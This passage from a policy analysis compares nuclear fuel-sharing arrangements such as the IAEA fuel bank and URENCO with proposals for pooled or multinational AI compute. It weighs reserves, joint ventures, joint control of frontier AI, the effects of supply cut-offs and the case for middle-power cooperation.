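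But renunciation could also be a bigger sacrifice for compute than for uranium. A country without enrichment can still run its reactors on imported fuel. If it gave up large data centres altogether, its hospitals and companies would have to run their AI on foreign machines. Sponsors would probably need to limit the condition to frontier training, as Forethought's plan does. More countries might accept that smaller sacrifice.

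### Reserves without conditions

This prediction applies least well to compute. No member of the IAEA's Board voted against the fuel bank in 2010, and no country is known to have drawn on it. One reason is that electricity companies refuel their reactors only every year or two and can usually choose between several suppliers. AI developers need chips every day and often cannot get as many as they want. A reserve that offered them cheap computing time would probably be fully booked as soon as it opened.

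Overuse would then be the main problem. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats pooled compute such as EuroHPC as a commons, a shared resource in which one member's use leaves less for the others. It builds on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had long managed successfully. These communities tended to have clear membership, contributions matched to benefits, rules that users could help change, and monitors who answered to the users. A compute reserve would need similar rules to decide who goes first, whereas the fuel bank has not needed a queue because nobody has applied.

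An emergency reserve, available only after a cut-off, could still go unused for the same reasons as the fuel bank. It might also lack what users have lost. In June 2026, foreign users lost access to two models but kept their chips, so spare chips would not have restored their access. The IAEA's bank has a similar limit because it holds no finished fuel assemblies.

A reserve could protect against a repeat of June 2026 only if it held copies of the models, which a cautious supplier would not want to release.

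### Joint ventures and where they build

URENCO's three founding countries already had centrifuge programmes, and the company built plants in each of them. In the offers to Iran, the main dispute was often over where to put the plant, and South Korea also says it would prefer a shared plant at home. Europe's gigafactories fit this preference for local sites, since the member states would share the public cost and the sites would all be inside the EU. Canada's entry into EuroHPC is a partial exception because Canadian users would depend on European hosts for those machines, but Canada is also building at home.

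Building at home can be slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the typical time from a project's approval to running chips:

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

They estimate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about 5.5% of its lifetime value. Germany could therefore save money by paying for chips in a country with shorter delays and using them remotely. Because chips age so quickly, an 18-month delay could also decide whether a project reaches the frontier. Governments never had such a strong reason to build enrichment plants abroad.

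Governments have a security reason not to build in the country where construction is fastest. The Emirates' figure excludes delays from the war with Iran, whose armed forces have publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the Emirates. A host can also cut off its partners by seizing the site or ordering the operator to exclude foreigners. If governments pool their capacity, they are more likely to spread it among members they trust than to put it all in one country. The prediction would be wrong if governments adopted Belfield's allied partnership and built nothing comparable at home.

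### Joint control of the frontier

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs only at the end of the process, and the Soviet Union refused to open its territory first. Later schemes mostly left existing national plants alone, and Yudin found no country with enrichment technology that was willing to seriously discuss converting its own plants. Britain came closest to an exception when it put its civil centrifuge programme into URENCO and accepted a unanimity rule. But it was trying to catch up with the United States rather than protect a lead, and it kept the option of using the technology for its own defence.

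The US government's actions in 2026 fit the prediction. It withdrew two models from foreign users without publicly consulting its allies, and gave some American firms access first. The October decision on Britain's AI Security Institute let British officials examine models early but gave them no power to block a release.

Governments could find joint control easier to accept than they did in 1946, because companies own most of the leading AI systems, whereas the bomb programmes belonged to governments themselves. Some company leaders have asked for international rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the G7 leaders that countries needed an international forum to set standards for testing, though such a forum would fall well short of joint control.

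Fear of the technology itself could be a stronger motive. A government that came to think it could lose control of its own AI systems would have a reason to accept shared limits even while it was ahead. Enrichment plants posed no such threat to the governments that owned them. A serious accident might persuade both leading countries at once, but even after Hiroshima showed how destructive nuclear weapons were, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give up what first.

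### Cut-offs and the urge to build

The nuclear record is mixed on whether a cut-off leads customers to build their own capacity. Iran cites its dispute over Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home, although Iran broke the contract first. When Ukraine lost its Russian supply, it signed contracts with Western companies and did not build an enrichment plant. A cut-off clearly drives customers away from the old supplier, but they may build their own capacity only if they cannot find another supplier they trust.

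The events of 2026 support the stronger claim less than they first seem to. The cut-off may have strengthened support for the EU's plans, but it did not cause them. Macron promised more money for French AI within days of the American order, and the Commission opened the gigafactory bidding almost seven weeks after it, but the gigafactory programme was more than a year old by then. The Commission had also published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. That package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and targets €422 billion in total investment over a decade, though the Commission has not confirmed how to finance it.

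China's response to chip controls is better evidence, because the restrictions have lasted for years and the government has backed its own chipmakers with large sums. But China had been trying to build a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so the controls probably accelerated an existing policy.

Buyers of models may also be able to follow Ukraine's example. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. Many Chinese models are free to download, and neither Beijing nor Washington can take away a copy that a government runs on its own machines. Some governments would distrust Chinese models for other reasons, but their availability makes a national frontier programme less urgent.

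There are fewer alternatives for advanced chips, and the planned European data centres would not end Europe's dependence on the United States for them. If an American company stopped providing cloud services, the data centres would help because Europeans could run other models on machines they already had. They would help much less if Washington blocked chip sales, since Europe could not replace the machines as they aged.

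### The case for pooling

Supporters of multinational projects draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts, arguing that the cost of compute will push governments to cooperate in a way that uranium never did. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concedes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but argues that middle powers can preserve real choices if they act together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing recognition that these countries need to cooperate and argues that Britain should help lead that cooperation.

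Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a coalition that includes the United States. They argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because land, electricity, capital and parts of the supply chain are spread across many countries. Members could approve one another's investments faster, work together on critical minerals, and share safety research and incident reports. Each country would keep its own data centres, so the coalition would require far less trust than a jointly owned plant.

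The strongest part of the hopeful argument is that countries have a motive to pool compute. Most cannot afford a frontier AI programme alone, so pooling may be their only way to have one, whereas each of URENCO's members could have built its own enrichment plant. Canada's move towards EuroHPC is also early evidence that cooperation can extend beyond Europe.

The numbers support the sceptics. By the figures Abecassis and colleagues use, the other G7 countries together had about 7% as much computing capacity as the United States in October 2025. Pooling that capacity would not necessarily give them enough to compete. The gigafactories would raise the European figure considerably if companies build them on time and the leading American developers do not grow much faster in the meantime.

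Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, questions whether Europe needs to compete at that scale. In Nolan's article, she recommends alliances among like-minded countries and smaller, more efficient models that can run in smaller data centres. If the gap in ability is only a few percentage points, a race to close it may not be worth the cost. Smaller models would make pooling more achievable, because members could meet most of their ordinary needs without a frontier programme. The argument is less convincing for defence or cybersecurity, where a small advantage may matter more.

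Ostrom's research gives some reason for optimism about shared compute, since it shows that groups can share a scarce resource for generations without a central owner. But the successful communities usually had outside authorities that accepted their right to make their own rules. URENCO's governments had similar freedom over their technology because they made their own centrifuges. A European or Canadian pool that buys American chips would have to accept the US government's conditions, which could restrict who joins and what they train even if the United States is not a member.
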